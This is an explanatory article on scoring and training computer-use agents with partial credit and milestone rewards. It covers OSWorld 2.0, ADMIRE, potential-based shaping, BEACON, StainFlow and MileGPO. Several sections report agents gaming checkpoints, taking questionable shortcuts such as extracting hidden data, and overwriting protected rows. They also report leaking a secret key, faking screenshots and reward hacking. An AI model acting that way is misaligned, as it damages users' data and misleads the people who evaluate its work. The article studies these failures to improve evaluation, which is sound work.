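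Higher progress did not always mean more completed tasks. AgentCPM-GUI-8B made slightly more progress than UI-Venus-Navi-7B (40.39% against 39.08%) but completed two tasks, while UI-Venus-Navi-7B completed seven. The step ratio needs to be read alongside progress, because it can make an agent that reaches only the easy early milestones look efficient. On the English tasks, UI-TARS-7B-DPO needed only 0.95 times as many steps as a person but succeeded on 5.88% of those tasks.

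The longest tasks are in *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026), which has 32 everyday projects collected from people with varied backgrounds. A project can take thousands of steps across many web applications, and later stages depend on earlier decisions, calculations and files. Programs and model judges check the results against an average of 195 criteria per project. No agent completed a whole project, but the strongest model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks, or 38.5% with a more capable harness.

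The share of subtasks completed can still separate the agents, but it measures something different from a score on separate short tasks. Chua ran some of the subtasks in isolation with the same criteria, and agents did substantially better on them than within a project. A high score on short tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the same work as part of a longer project.

### Credit for work that is useless unfinished

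The most common complaint about partial credit is that a partly finished task is often useless to the user. An agent can earn high partial credit while completing few tasks. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, reports an average rubric score of 78.4 on a sample of 25 tasks for an agent that passed only 32% of them.

Unfinished or careless work can also be worse than none. *OS-Omni* (2026) describes an agent that submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another that made five confirmed bookings but duplicated one and left one out. The second agent would score 80% on a checklist of the five required bookings, but the user would have to notice the error, cancel the duplicate and make the missing booking, perhaps at a higher price.

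Partial credit measures how far an agent has come, which developers have good reason to want to know, and it works as long as nobody presents it as a success rate. Publishing the binary score next to it takes no extra work and prevents most of the confusion.

The evaluator can also improve the list by adding conditions that the agent must not break, such as "there is exactly one transfer", and withholding all credit if the agent breaks one. OSWorld 2.0 checks for side effects on some tasks but reports them separately from the score. In one task, an agent pushed its code to a repository as asked but published a secret key with it. In another, an agent filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio when about 398 MB was free. Separate reports make it easy to study safety on its own, but a reader who sees only the main score will miss such damage.

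### Valid shortcuts and gamed checkpoints

Milestone scoring can penalise an agent for finding a better route. Every subgoal in OSWorld-Pro names an application, so an agent that gets the same result in a different program may lose credit. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on OSWorld 2.0 writing code, calling programs directly or editing files, and a list of screens to visit would have missed much of that work. Scoring the final state instead avoids most of this problem.

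But a shortcut isn't always valid. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a workbook. It edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. A check of the final workbook can catch this if the check's developers thought to include that row.

Agents can game checkpoints that miss something important. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route. If the script checks only the places along the way, an agent can earn credit for a driving route. OSWorld 2.0 looks for such loopholes through manual checks, hostile tests written by coding agents, and reviews of strong agents' runs. Two people also complete every task to confirm that it is solvable and that the checkpoints cover the main work.

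They also found that agents often took questionable shortcuts when they met an obstacle. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the agents extracted hidden data from applications in about 14% of tasks and bypassed the visible interface in about 33%. Whether this is clever or dishonest depends on the request. Reading a price from a page's code is harmless if the user only wants the price, but a user testing whether the page works needs the agent to use the page.

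WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical and command-line work, uses stricter scoring. Its judge reads the whole run and removes all credit if it finds any of nine forbidden shortcuts, such as a faked screenshot or a made-up measurement. This catches cheating that leaves a perfect final state, but an honest run that the judge wrongly flags also loses all its credit.

### When the benchmark is wrong

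A score also depends on whether the checks work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports an audit of 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Of these verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. The agent had succeeded in 16 of those cases, and the task was broken in the other seven. Given the sample size, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 22%.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
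|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

In a WebArena task, the agent correctly listed the five posts that recommended a single book, but the script rejected the answer. An OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena, which checks individual fields in business records, had no confirmed errors, although 24 runs are too few to rule out an error rate of 10%.

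The auditors looked only at failures, so they could not tell how many passes were undeserved, and their results do not show that agents are better than their scores. If an agent had a recorded score of 80% and 14% of its failures were wrongly rejected successes, as in OSWorld, correcting them would add about three points, and undeserved passes could cancel that gain. The rate may also be higher for strong agents, because an impossible task remains a failure however good the agent becomes.

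Long lists of checkpoints make the binary score especially sensitive to checkpoint errors. Suppose each of 27 checkpoints wrongly rejects correct work 1% of the time, independently of the others. A perfect agent would average a partial score of 99% but a binary score of only about 76%. OSWorld 2.0 also looks for checkpoints that reject correct work. It allows for harmless differences in formatting where it can define what counts as correct, and otherwise tightens the instruction or drops the task.

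## Rewarding an agent for milestones during training

Suppose a phone agent has to delete a particular note in the Android app Markor. It must open the app, select the note, tap the delete button and confirm, which makes four milestones. The agent tries eight times. In one run, it reaches the confirmation box but taps Cancel. In the other seven, it opens the app and scrolls without selecting the note.

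GRPO, introduced at the start, compares each run's reward with its group's. The result is called the run's advantage:

A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With an outcome reward, all eight advantages are 0, so the agent learns nothing from the near miss. A better judge of whole runs, such as OS-Themis, would not help, because it would correctly fail all eight.

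If the reward is instead the share of milestones reached, the near miss scores 0.75 and each of the others 0.25, so the average is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.165. The near miss then has an advantage of about +2.6, and each of the others has about −0.4.

During training, agents often make some progress on a task but fail to complete it. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a small model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that the agent carries out through text commands. Between 39% and 47% of the runs reached at least one milestone but failed the task. Even at the end of training, about 55% of the samples had an advantage close to zero.

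The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) warns that overly dense rewards encourage reward hacking, in which the agent collects reward without doing the task.

### ADMIRE

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues describe ADMIRE, a method for training phone agents that they released in February 2026. In each round, the agent attempts four tasks eight times each, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and a script marks every attempt as a success or a failure. ADMIRE then works as follows:

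1. If an attempt succeeded and the task has no milestones yet, GPT-4o reads the successful run and lists its essential steps. It replaces names, dates and other details with placeholders.
2. If the task already has a list, GPT-4o compares it with the new successful run. It keeps the list unless the run shows a better way, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling.
3. A small text model, Sentence-BERT, measures how similar the description of each action is to the next milestone on the list. If the similarity s is above 0.75, the milestone counts as reached and ADMIRE moves on to the next one.
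4. Each step receives a milestone reward m, which depends on whether the run succeeded.

In a successful run, m equals s at the steps that reach a milestone and 0 everywhere else. Zheng and colleagues chose this because successful runs often contain wasted steps that don't deserve extra credit. In a failed run, every step earns something:

m = k/K + 0.5 × s at a step that reaches a milestone, and m = k/K at any other step

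where K is the number of milestones on the list and k is the number reached so far. The total reward for a step is

R = outcome + 0.5 × format + λ × m, with λ = 0.3 × 0.99^epoch

The outcome is 1 for every step of a successful run and 0 for every step of a failed one. The format term is −1 if the agent writes an invalid action and 0 otherwise. The weight λ halves about every 69 epochs (rounds of training), so the outcome matters more as training continues. Unlike ordinary GRPO, ADMIRE calculates advantages by comparing each step's reward with the average over all steps in the group, so two steps of the same run can have different advantages.

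ADMIRE can't produce a list of milestones for a task until the agent has completed that task at least once, so it helps with tasks the agent occasionally solves but not with those it never solves. If the agent had never deleted a note before, the eight failed attempts would still provide no signal. In Zheng and colleagues' training run, 83.8% of tasks had a list after 100 epochs and 92.7% had one at the end.

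### One successful run and one failed run

Here are the rewards for a successful attempt at the note task and for the near miss, with λ at its starting value of 0.3. The similarities are invented, with 0.90 for opening the app and tapping delete, and 0.80 for selecting the note and confirming.

| Step | Successful run | Reward | Failed run | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens Markor | 1 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 1.27 | Opens Markor | 0.3 × (0.25 + 0.45) = 0.21 |
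| 2 | Scrolls down | 1.00 | Scrolls down | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 |
| 3 | Selects the note | 1 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 1.24 | Selects the note | 0.3 × (0.50 + 0.40) = 0.27 |
| 4 | Taps delete | 1 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 1.27 | Taps delete | 0.3 × (0.75 + 0.45) = 0.36 |
| 5 | Confirms | 1 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 1.24 | Taps Cancel | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 |
| 6 | Declares the task done | 1.00 | Declares the task done | 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225 |

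A step in a failed run can earn at most 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, while a valid step in a successful run earns at least 1. So when a group contains both kinds of run, the successful one always gets more credit.

When no run in a group succeeds, milestones provide the only signal. If each of the other seven runs opens Markor and then scrolls for five steps, the average reward over all 48 steps is 0.114. Selecting the note and tapping delete both score well above this average, as the trainer wants. But tapping Cancel also scores above it, at 0.225, so training would make the agent more likely to cancel.

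One success is enough to correct this error. If the successful run in the table replaces one of the seven, the average rises to 0.248. Tapping delete is still above the average, but tapping Cancel is now slightly below it. The error therefore matters most for tasks on which the agent rarely succeeds, which are also the tasks that most need a milestone reward.

### How well ADMIRE works

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, with each kind of reward. For the process reward, GPT-4o judged whether each step was helpful. They tested the agents on AndroidWorld, the training environment, and on MobileMiniWob++, a set of 92 short tasks in a single simulated app.

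| Reward in training | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome reward | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| Process reward | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| ADMIRE | 44.0% | 61.1% |

The model trained with ADMIRE completed five more AndroidWorld tasks than with the outcome reward and nine more than with the process reward. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters also did best with ADMIRE, scoring 31.0% on AndroidWorld, compared with 26.7% and 27.5% with the other two rewards.

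The results for hard tasks are much less certain than they look. The model solved 19.0% of them after training with ADMIRE, 9.5% after training with the outcome reward and 14.3% before training. Zheng and colleagues present this as evidence that ADMIRE is especially useful on long tasks. Their appendix doesn't give the number of tasks at each difficulty level, but the percentages fit a split of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks into 63 easy, 32 medium and 21 hard. With that split, the model would have solved 4 hard tasks after training with ADMIRE, 2 with the outcome reward and 3 before training, so ADMIRE's gain over the untrained model would be one task.

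The results by difficulty also don't match the overall scores. For ADMIRE, they add up to 51 tasks, which is 44.0%. For the outcome reward, they add up to 42 tasks, but its overall score corresponds to 46. For the process reward, they add up to 40 instead of 42. The breakdown may come from a different set of test runs.

Zheng and colleagues also changed parts of the reward one at a time. Performance fell most when they removed k/K from failed runs, so the partial credit seems to account for much of the reward's benefit. Adding k/K to successful runs made the agent worse. Keeping λ constant did no harm, and the score on MobileMiniWob++ rose slightly, to 62.0%.

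The evidence for revising the milestones is weaker. With fixed lists written by people, the agent scored 41.4% on AndroidWorld and 63.0% on MobileMiniWob++. The average, 52.2%, is nearly the same as ADMIRE's 52.6%. ADMIRE's practical advantage is that nobody has to write the lists. It also adds little training time, with an average epoch taking 188 seconds, compared with 167 for the outcome reward and 388 for the process reward.

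### Potential-based reward shaping

An extra reward can change which behaviour earns the most reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to avoid this. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides of the same title describe an agent that researchers in the 1990s trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

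The solution is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which measures how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. An agent that rides towards the goal and back again gains some reward and then loses the same amount.

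Adding up the extra rewards over a run of T steps gives

[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_{T+1}) − Φ(s₁)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the potential is defined as zero once the run is over, only −Φ(s₁) is left, which depends only on where the agent started. The extra rewards therefore change the expected total of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that this also holds for policies that are nearly the best.

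Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an extra reward without this form can make a worse policy look best unless more is known about the environment.

Milestones are a natural source of potentials. One of Ng and colleagues' experiments used a grid in which the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They estimated how promising a state was from the number of subgoals completed, n:

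Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. If t is 20, the potential rises from −18 at the start to −2 when the agent has all four flags. The state has to include which flags the agent has collected, because its position alone doesn't determine n. Potentials like this one substantially reduced learning time.

In the note task, let the potential Φ be the share of milestones that currently hold, with γ = 1. In the failed run, the agent receives +0.25 each for opening the app, selecting the note and opening the confirmation box. Tapping Cancel closes the box and gives a reward of −0.25. Ending the run sets the potential to zero and gives −0.50. The rewards sum to zero, but only the last two steps are penalised.

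If a GRPO trainer adds up each run's rewards and gives the run a single advantage, this zero total means that all eight failed runs score zero, as they did with the outcome reward. Potential-based shaping can therefore only help a training method that gives credit to individual steps.

### Does ADMIRE's reward have this form?

ADMIRE's reward is not potential-based, for several reasons:

- It pays for the level of progress at every step, not for changes in it. After three milestones, a failing agent earns 0.225 for each further step, even if it only waits.
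- The agent cannot lose progress. When it taps Cancel, ADMIRE still counts three milestones as reached.
- The same action in the same state earns a different milestone reward depending on whether the run later succeeds. A potential depends only on the state.
- ADMIRE compares a milestone with a description of the action, without checking what happened on the phone.

Ng and colleagues' guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and the policy with the highest ADMIRE reward may not be the one that completes the most tasks. The agent won't necessarily learn something harmful, though. The outcome reward outweighs the milestone reward whenever a group contains a success, and the results on AndroidWorld suggest that the method helps overall.

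This protection works only if the weight λ is below two thirds, because a step in a failed run can earn up to 1.5 × λ, which must stay below 1. When Zheng and colleagues started with λ at 0.9, a failed step could earn 1.35, and performance fell. They also suggest that the milestone reward had begun to overshadow the final goal. With λ between 0.3 and 0.75, results on AndroidWorld were consistently good.

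The last of the four differences is the most worrying, because the agent can earn credit for a milestone without achieving it. If it tries to tap the delete button and misses, the description of the action can still match the milestone. Placeholders also remove the note's name from a milestone such as "select the note", so selecting the wrong note could match equally well. An agent that deletes the wrong note could match all four milestones and earn 0.42 for the step that confirms the deletion. If every attempt in the group failed, this step would earn the highest reward, even though it destroyed the user's data.

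Zheng and colleagues tested the matching on 500 pairs of milestones and action descriptions that people had labelled. Sentence-BERT judged 81.3% of the pairs correctly and GPT-4o 85.4%. But the labels only record whether the two texts match, not whether the action worked. About half of the pairs were true matches, which is probably a higher share than in training. If only one comparison in five were a true match, and the error rate were 18.7% for both kinds of pair, only about 52% of the milestones that ADMIRE counted would be true matches.

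The wording of the milestones makes the reward depend on the route as well. When GPT-4o revises a list, its instructions require each item to be an executable step that begins with a verb. These are the kind of milestones that fail the test of route independence. Because ADMIRE only looks for the next item on the list, an agent that takes another route can stop earning credit halfway. Zheng and colleagues observed this on the note-deletion task. With a fixed list, agents mostly reached the first two of the four milestones, while with a revised list they continued to reach all four late in training. (ProgRM and MileGPO are two methods that assign credit without a fixed list.)

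A trainer could fix some of these problems without giving up milestones. Checking the screen or the app's database would prevent credit for missed clicks and wrong notes. Rewarding only changes in progress would remove the reward for waiting, and deducting credit when the agent undoes a milestone would penalise it for pressing Cancel.

Most practical methods, including MiRA, which trains web agents with subgoals, don't satisfy the conditions exactly. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that exact shaping is rarely practical in complex environments because the true potentials are unknown, so researchers give up the guarantee for a reward that is easier to learn from. A later version, *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026), states that the guarantee doesn't apply to MiRA's training objective. It also argues for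 intermediate rewards on the grounds that agents getting stuck partway through a task accounted for 42% to 49% of failures on WebArena across the models tested.

### A potential-based reward in coding

Coding agents work in a setting where progress is much easier to measure, because a program can run the tests after every change. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, use this to reward changes in potential. For an agent that fixes bugs, the potential is

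Φ = 0.05 × (share of relevant files seen) + 0.2 × (test score)

The test score is the share of failing tests that the agent has fixed. If the agent breaks any previously passing tests, the score falls by 0.1 plus half the share of previously passing tests that it has broken. The agent can't earn more by reading the same file again.

An agent earns nothing by causing damage and then repairing it. If it breaks 10% of the working tests and then repairs them, the test score falls by 0.15 and rises again, so the agent loses 0.03 in reward and then regains it.

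SWE-MILE rewards each step for the change in potential plus a small share of later gains and losses, because a correct edit often depends on an earlier search. It also rewards the outcome relative to other attempts at the same task. The strict guarantee doesn't hold, because a failed run keeps the credit for the state it ends in and because sharing credit backwards changes the form of the reward.

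Cui and colleagues tested their agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It solved 63.8% of them, compared with 58.2% after training with ordinary GRPO and 53.6% before training. It took 82 turns, compared with 114 for the GRPO agent. The score fell to 60.7% when they removed the credit for tests, and to 62.0% when they removed the credit for files.

They run the tests in a second copy of the agent's environment so that the agent can keep working, which added only about two seconds per run. A trainer of computer-use agents could do something similar with a copy of the desktop, but would have to write the checks first, whereas most software projects already come with tests.

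### BEACON: comparing attempts stage by stage

Wang, Yan and colleagues' method, BEACON, divides each run at its milestones and compares attempts within each stage. The near miss in the note task would have three completed segments, each ending in a milestone, and one unfinished segment. Every step in a completed segment earns

r = R × 0.95^(number of steps left until the milestone)

where R is a fixed reward for a milestone. Steps in the unfinished segment earn nothing.

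BEACON then adds two advantages to get the final one. The first is the ordinary GRPO advantage, based on whether the whole run succeeded. The second compares the step's reward with the average reward per step in the same segment, over all runs that reached the segment's milestone.

Suppose R is 1, one run reaches the first milestone in two steps, and another takes ten. Their average rewards per step are 0.975 and 0.803, and the average of the two is 0.889. Both steps of the faster run earn more than this. The first step of the slower run earns only 0.630, so its advantage is −0.26. A mistake later in either run doesn't affect the comparison.

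However, the formula doesn't reward a run for getting further than the others, because it only compares runs that reached the same milestone. In the group of eight failed attempts, only one run reached the third milestone, and its third segment is a single step, the tap on delete. This step can only be compared with itself, so its advantage is zero. BEACON can therefore teach the agent to reach a milestone quickly, but when only one attempt gets that far, it helps less than one would expect from the reward alone.

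One published experiment supports this reading. Changing the factor from 0.95 to 1 gives all steps in completed segments the same reward, so every segment advantage is zero and only GRPO is left. This version scored 71.8% on ALFWorld, almost the same as GRPO's 72.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, it scored 64.1% against GRPO's 56.8%, a gap the formula doesn't explain. Each score comes from 128 test samples and one random seed, so the difference could be due to chance.

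These success rates are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares different actions taken from the same state, and ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 21.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 65.0% | 25.8% |
| BEACON | 91.4% | 75.6% | 45.3% |

The gain was largest on the longest ALFWorld tasks, where BEACON scored 92.9% and GRPO 53.5%. But these scores are identical to those for one type of task, in which the agent has to find two objects, so the gain may reflect something about that type of task as well as its length.

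The most important experiment removed the comparison of whole runs, so the agent learned only from segments. Its success rate on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, far below GRPO's. Wang, Yan and colleagues explain that segment rewards can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. On WebShop, where reaching a milestone is more closely tied to completing the task, the same version still scored 67.9%. A trainer who uses milestones should therefore also keep the outcome reward.

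BEACON tolerates missed milestones fairly well. When Wang, Yan and colleagues hid half of them, the score on ALFWorld fell to 82.8%, still ten points above GRPO. Dividing runs at random points gave 74.2%, so most of the gain comes from dividing them at real milestones. The researchers did not test a mixture of real and false milestones, which an imperfect detector would produce.

Zheng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on these tasks with groups of eight attempts, which allows a rough comparison with ADMIRE. With the outcome reward as the baseline, ADMIRE raised success from 75.8% to 78.1% on ALFWorld and from 50.0% to 57.0% on WebShop. BEACON's gains over GRPO were about 19 points on both. The training settings differed, so this isn't a fair comparison. One plausible reason for the gap is that BEACON detects milestones from the environment's feedback, such as a message that the agent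 has picked up an object, while ADMIRE relies on matching text.

That reliable feedback also limits how far the results apply to computer-use agents. All three environments work through text and report state changes clearly, while a desktop agent would need a detector and a verifier, both of which can make mistakes.

BEACON also assumes that once an agent reaches a milestone, its chances of success depend on the current state and not on how it got there. This assumption is reasonable for picking up a cup but less so for the sales task, where an agent that deletes the other regions' rows reaches the same milestone as one that filters them out. Comparing whole runs may catch such damage if the final check covers it.

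### Saving the machine at each milestone

None of these rewards gets an agent to complete a task that it always fails. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Shanghai Qiji Zhifeng uses milestones to collect successful examples of such tasks, which its computer-use agents can then learn to imitate.

NorthCUA's developers trained it with GRPO using only the outcome reward, and did not reward milestones. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward, so the developers first had the agent attempt each task at least five times and kept only the tasks where the outcomes differed between attempts. This left about 1,500 desktop tasks and 500 web tasks.

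For hard tasks that remain unsolved in ordinary collection, they search for a solution one milestone at a time:

1. A planning model reads the request and the code of the final check. It proposes a series of milestones, each with its own check.
2. The agent attempts the first milestone repeatedly. When an attempt passes the check, the system saves a copy of the machine along with the agent's notes on what it has done, what it has found and what remains.
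3. New attempts start from the saved copy and work towards the next milestone. If one fails, the copy is still available for another try.
4. After the last milestone, the original check examines the complete result. If it passes, the path from the start of the task to the end becomes a demonstration, without the failed branches.

The acting agent receives guidance about its current subtask but doesn't see the values in the checks. The system can also keep a failed state that looks recoverable. The agent then has to correct the mistake before moving on, which provides examples of recovery.

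Saving the state at each milestone can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. Suppose a task has ten milestones and each attempt at a milestone succeeds half the time. If the agent started over after every failure, it would need 1,024 runs on average to complete the task, with about 2,050 attempts at individual milestones. If it resumed from the last saved state instead, it would need about 20 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent, the milestone checks are always right and every saved state is equally good to continue from.

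In one example, the agent had to build a futuristic greenhouse café in the 3D program Blender, starting from an empty scene. Three branches each built a frame, and in one the upper ring missed the posts. The agent continued from the good frames and added the furniture and solar panels, but one branch put the solar cells in the wrong place. In the last stage, three branches started from the same furnished café, so the agent could try different finishes without rebuilding the frame. One left the glass opaque, which hid the interior, and the other two passed the full check.

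If a milestone check passes a subtask by mistake, the attempts that build on it are wasted, but the final check should keep the bad result out of the complete demonstrations. The developers also keep parts of unfinished runs as examples of single subtasks. These examples depend on the milestone checks alone, so a false pass could teach the agent the wrong thing.

The developers selected about 3,000 successful runs, totalling 310,000 steps or roughly 100 per run, for the training stage that follows broad practice on many applications. They do not report how many of these runs came from the milestone search, so its contribution to NorthCUA's performance is unknown.

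## Assigning credit without a fixed milestone list

ADMIRE keeps one list of milestones per task. *StainFlow* (Hao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) calls such lists "subjective and singular". Someone has to decide what counts as progress, and the list usually describes one way of doing the task. An agent that reaches the right file by another route, such as search, a share menu or its recent history, may earn no credit for real progress. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a list ignores the actions between milestones. In the sales task, an agent could earn the same credit whether it took 3 steps or 30 between opening the spreadsheet and filtering it.

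The complaint about routes is fair for lists of actions, such as ADMIRE's, but weaker for lists of states that pass the route-independence test. The complaint about the steps between milestones applies to any list.

### Steps that successful runs share

*ProgRM* (2025) describes a method that predates ADMIRE by nine months and already allows for several routes. It works as follows:

1. It collects successful runs of a task and groups similar ones. Two runs are similar if they share a long common subsequence, meaning a series of actions that occurs in both in the same order, possibly with other actions in between. The similarity is the length of this series divided by the length of the shorter run.
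2. It keeps the actions that all the runs in a group share, as a "recipe" for that route.
3. To label any run, including a failed one, it picks the recipe that the run completes the most of. A step that matches item κ of a recipe with L items gets a progress label of κ/L. Every other step keeps the previous label.
4. A model learns to predict these labels from the task, the past actions and the current screen.

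During training, the reward for a step is the rise in predicted progress:

r_t = Prog(s_t) − Prog(s_{t−1})

Suppose Markor had two ways to delete a note. One takes four steps: open the app, long-press the note, tap the bin and confirm. The other takes five: open the app, open the note, open its menu, choose Delete and confirm. The two routes share only the first and last steps, so their similarity is 2/4. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, each route gets its own recipe. An agent that takes the second route and stops at the confirmation box has completed 80% of that route's recipe, whereas a single list based on the first route would give it 25%.

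The reward is a change in progress, as in potential-based shaping. But a failed run keeps the reward for the progress it ends with, so shaping's guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same doesn't apply. The progress labels also never fall, so if the agent taps Cancel at the confirmation box, the label stays at 80%.

The developers tested the method on 150 tasks in the WikiHow app, using Qwen2.5-7B. After learning to imitate successful runs, the agent solved 56.0% of the tasks. Further training with a learned model of the outcome raised this to 58.7%, while training with the recipes instead raised it to 59.3%, a difference of one task. When the progress labels came from the benchmark's own milestones, the agent solved 62.0%, five more tasks than with the outcome model.

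The small gain from the recipes is surprising, because the outcome model accepted about 53% of the failed runs of the agent it had trained, while the recipe-based model accepted about 18% of its own agent's failures. However, the recipes often misplace progress. At the benchmark's milestones, the recipe-based model's estimate was off by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.036 for the model trained on the benchmark's labels. The recipe-based model also sometimes gave a high score to an agent that tapped thumbs-down on an article when the user had asked for thumbs-up.

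### Following the things the task mentions

StainFlow needs no earlier successes. A vision-language model reads the instruction and lists the entities that matter, such as an app, a note or a date, with a rule for recognising each one on the screen. It then checks every screenshot for them. Each entity has a score, which Hao and colleagues call its stain:

s_t = the model's confidence, if the entity is visible; otherwise γ × s_{t−1}

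The score fades after the entity disappears, with γ = 0.8 for lasting things such as the app and 0.5 for everything else.

A step becomes a candidate for a key step if an entity's score is at least 0.9 or has changed. The model then checks the candidate against screenshots from anywhere in the run in which the same entity was prominent or changing. It accepts the step only if the evidence establishes a new fact about the task. The reward is

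r = 0.4 × (weighted average of the entity scores) + 0.6 × (1 for a key step, otherwise 0)

Suppose the entities in the note task are Markor and the note, with equal weights. When both are clearly visible, a key step earns 1 and any other step earns 0.4. If the agent leaves for the home screen, the entities' scores fall to 0.8 and 0.5, and the step earns 0.26. An agent that waits on the right screen keeps earning 0.4 per step, and ADMIRE's reward has the same weakness.

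The first stage also filters out less than it seems to. A fading score counts as a change, so nearly every step after an entity first appears becomes a candidate. Most of the selection must therefore happen in the second stage, when the model checks the evidence.

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on AndroidWorld with several step rewards, each added to the outcome reward. The agent solved 48.3% of the tasks before training and 54.3% after training with the outcome reward alone.

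| Step reward | With Qwen3.5-9B as verifier | With Qwen3.5-27B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| ADMIRE's milestones | 56.9% | 57.8% |
| OS-Themis's milestones | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| StainFlow | 60.3% | 62.3% |

With the larger verifier, StainFlow solved about nine more tasks than the outcome reward and about two more than OS-Themis. The comparison with ADMIRE is not quite fair because Hao and colleagues gave each milestone step a reward of 1 and every other step 0, which leaves out ADMIRE's partial credit for failed runs. OS-Themis was designed to judge whole runs.

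Both parts of StainFlow seem to matter. With the smaller verifier, the agent solved 56.0% of tasks when entity scores were the only step reward, because failed runs then earned an average of 0.62 per step. It solved 57.8% when the verifier saw only the steps next to each candidate.

### Credit from many attempts at one task

A trainer can also infer milestones without a judge by comparing attempts. Suppose an agent attempts the sales task twelve times and succeeds six times. In five of the successes and one of the failures, the agent reaches a state where the finished chart fills the screen. It opens the email from the accounts department in all twelve attempts.

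Qian, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MileGPO*, score a state v as a possible milestone with

score(v) = max(p(v) − p, 0) + m(v) + 0.25 × C(v)

where p(v) is the success rate of the attempts that reach v, p is the success rate of all attempts, m(v) is the share of successes that reach v, and C(v), between 0 and 1, measures how well connected v is to other states. The last column below leaves out C(v).

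| State | Successes | Failures | p(v) − p | m(v) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chart fills the screen | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| The email is open | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the two states, only the enlarged chart is correlated with success, but enlarging it may contribute nothing. An agent that has built the right chart may enlarge it to check its work, while one that is lost never gets that far. If training rewards enlarging, the agent learns to enlarge charts. Opening the email is essential if the figures are nowhere else, but this can't be inferred from the attempts because the agent opened the email in all of them.

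The pattern could also be a coincidence. If six of the twelve attempts reach a state that has no bearing on the result, the chance that at least five of the six succeed is 4% (37 in 924). Among 50 such states, about two would show this pattern by chance.

The problem is worse when only one attempt in a group succeeds. With MileGPO's eight attempts per task, a pointless detour that only the successful attempt makes would score 1.88, again without C(v), while a real milestone that three failed attempts also reach would score 1.13.

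### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Qian and colleagues therefore check each candidate against a map of states and the actions that connect them, which they build by merging the eight attempts. For each step that leads into a candidate, they check whether it shortens the path to a successful end, and whether the attempts that took it succeeded more often than those that did something else from the same state. Candidates that pass get a higher score, and those with no support get a lower one or none.

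MileGPO also looks for traps. A state is a trap if only failed attempts reach it, and either several of them do or one keeps returning to it. A step earns credit for moving closer to a milestone and loses credit for moving closer to a trap. The trainer then compares each step only with others taken from the same state, so if all twelve attempts open the email with the same click from the same screen, that click gets no special credit.

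The second question gives better evidence than a simple count, but Qian and colleagues say that the result does not estimate a causal effect. One of their examples shows why. Two attempts had to buy a shirt on WebShop for less than $40. The successful one searched with the right price limit, and the failed one searched for $40 to $50. Weighting milestones by their scores gave the better search more credit, which Qian and colleagues present as a correction. But both searches listed the same shirt at $16.99, and both attempts opened it and chose the same colour and size. The failed attempt then bought it without selecting the "youth" fit. That omission probably caused the failure, so the better search got credit for a difference in outcome that arose from a later step.

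Two attempts can also show the same screen when their underlying states differ. For example, two agents may both see slide 4, but one has the right figures behind the chart and the other has the wrong ones. A convincing comparison of actions would restore the machine to a saved state and try each action many times. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 40% one takes nearly 100 attempts per action, so few trainers could do this at every step. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a less demanding use of saved states. It takes them from successful expert runs and trains the agent at those where it chooses different actions on repeated tries.

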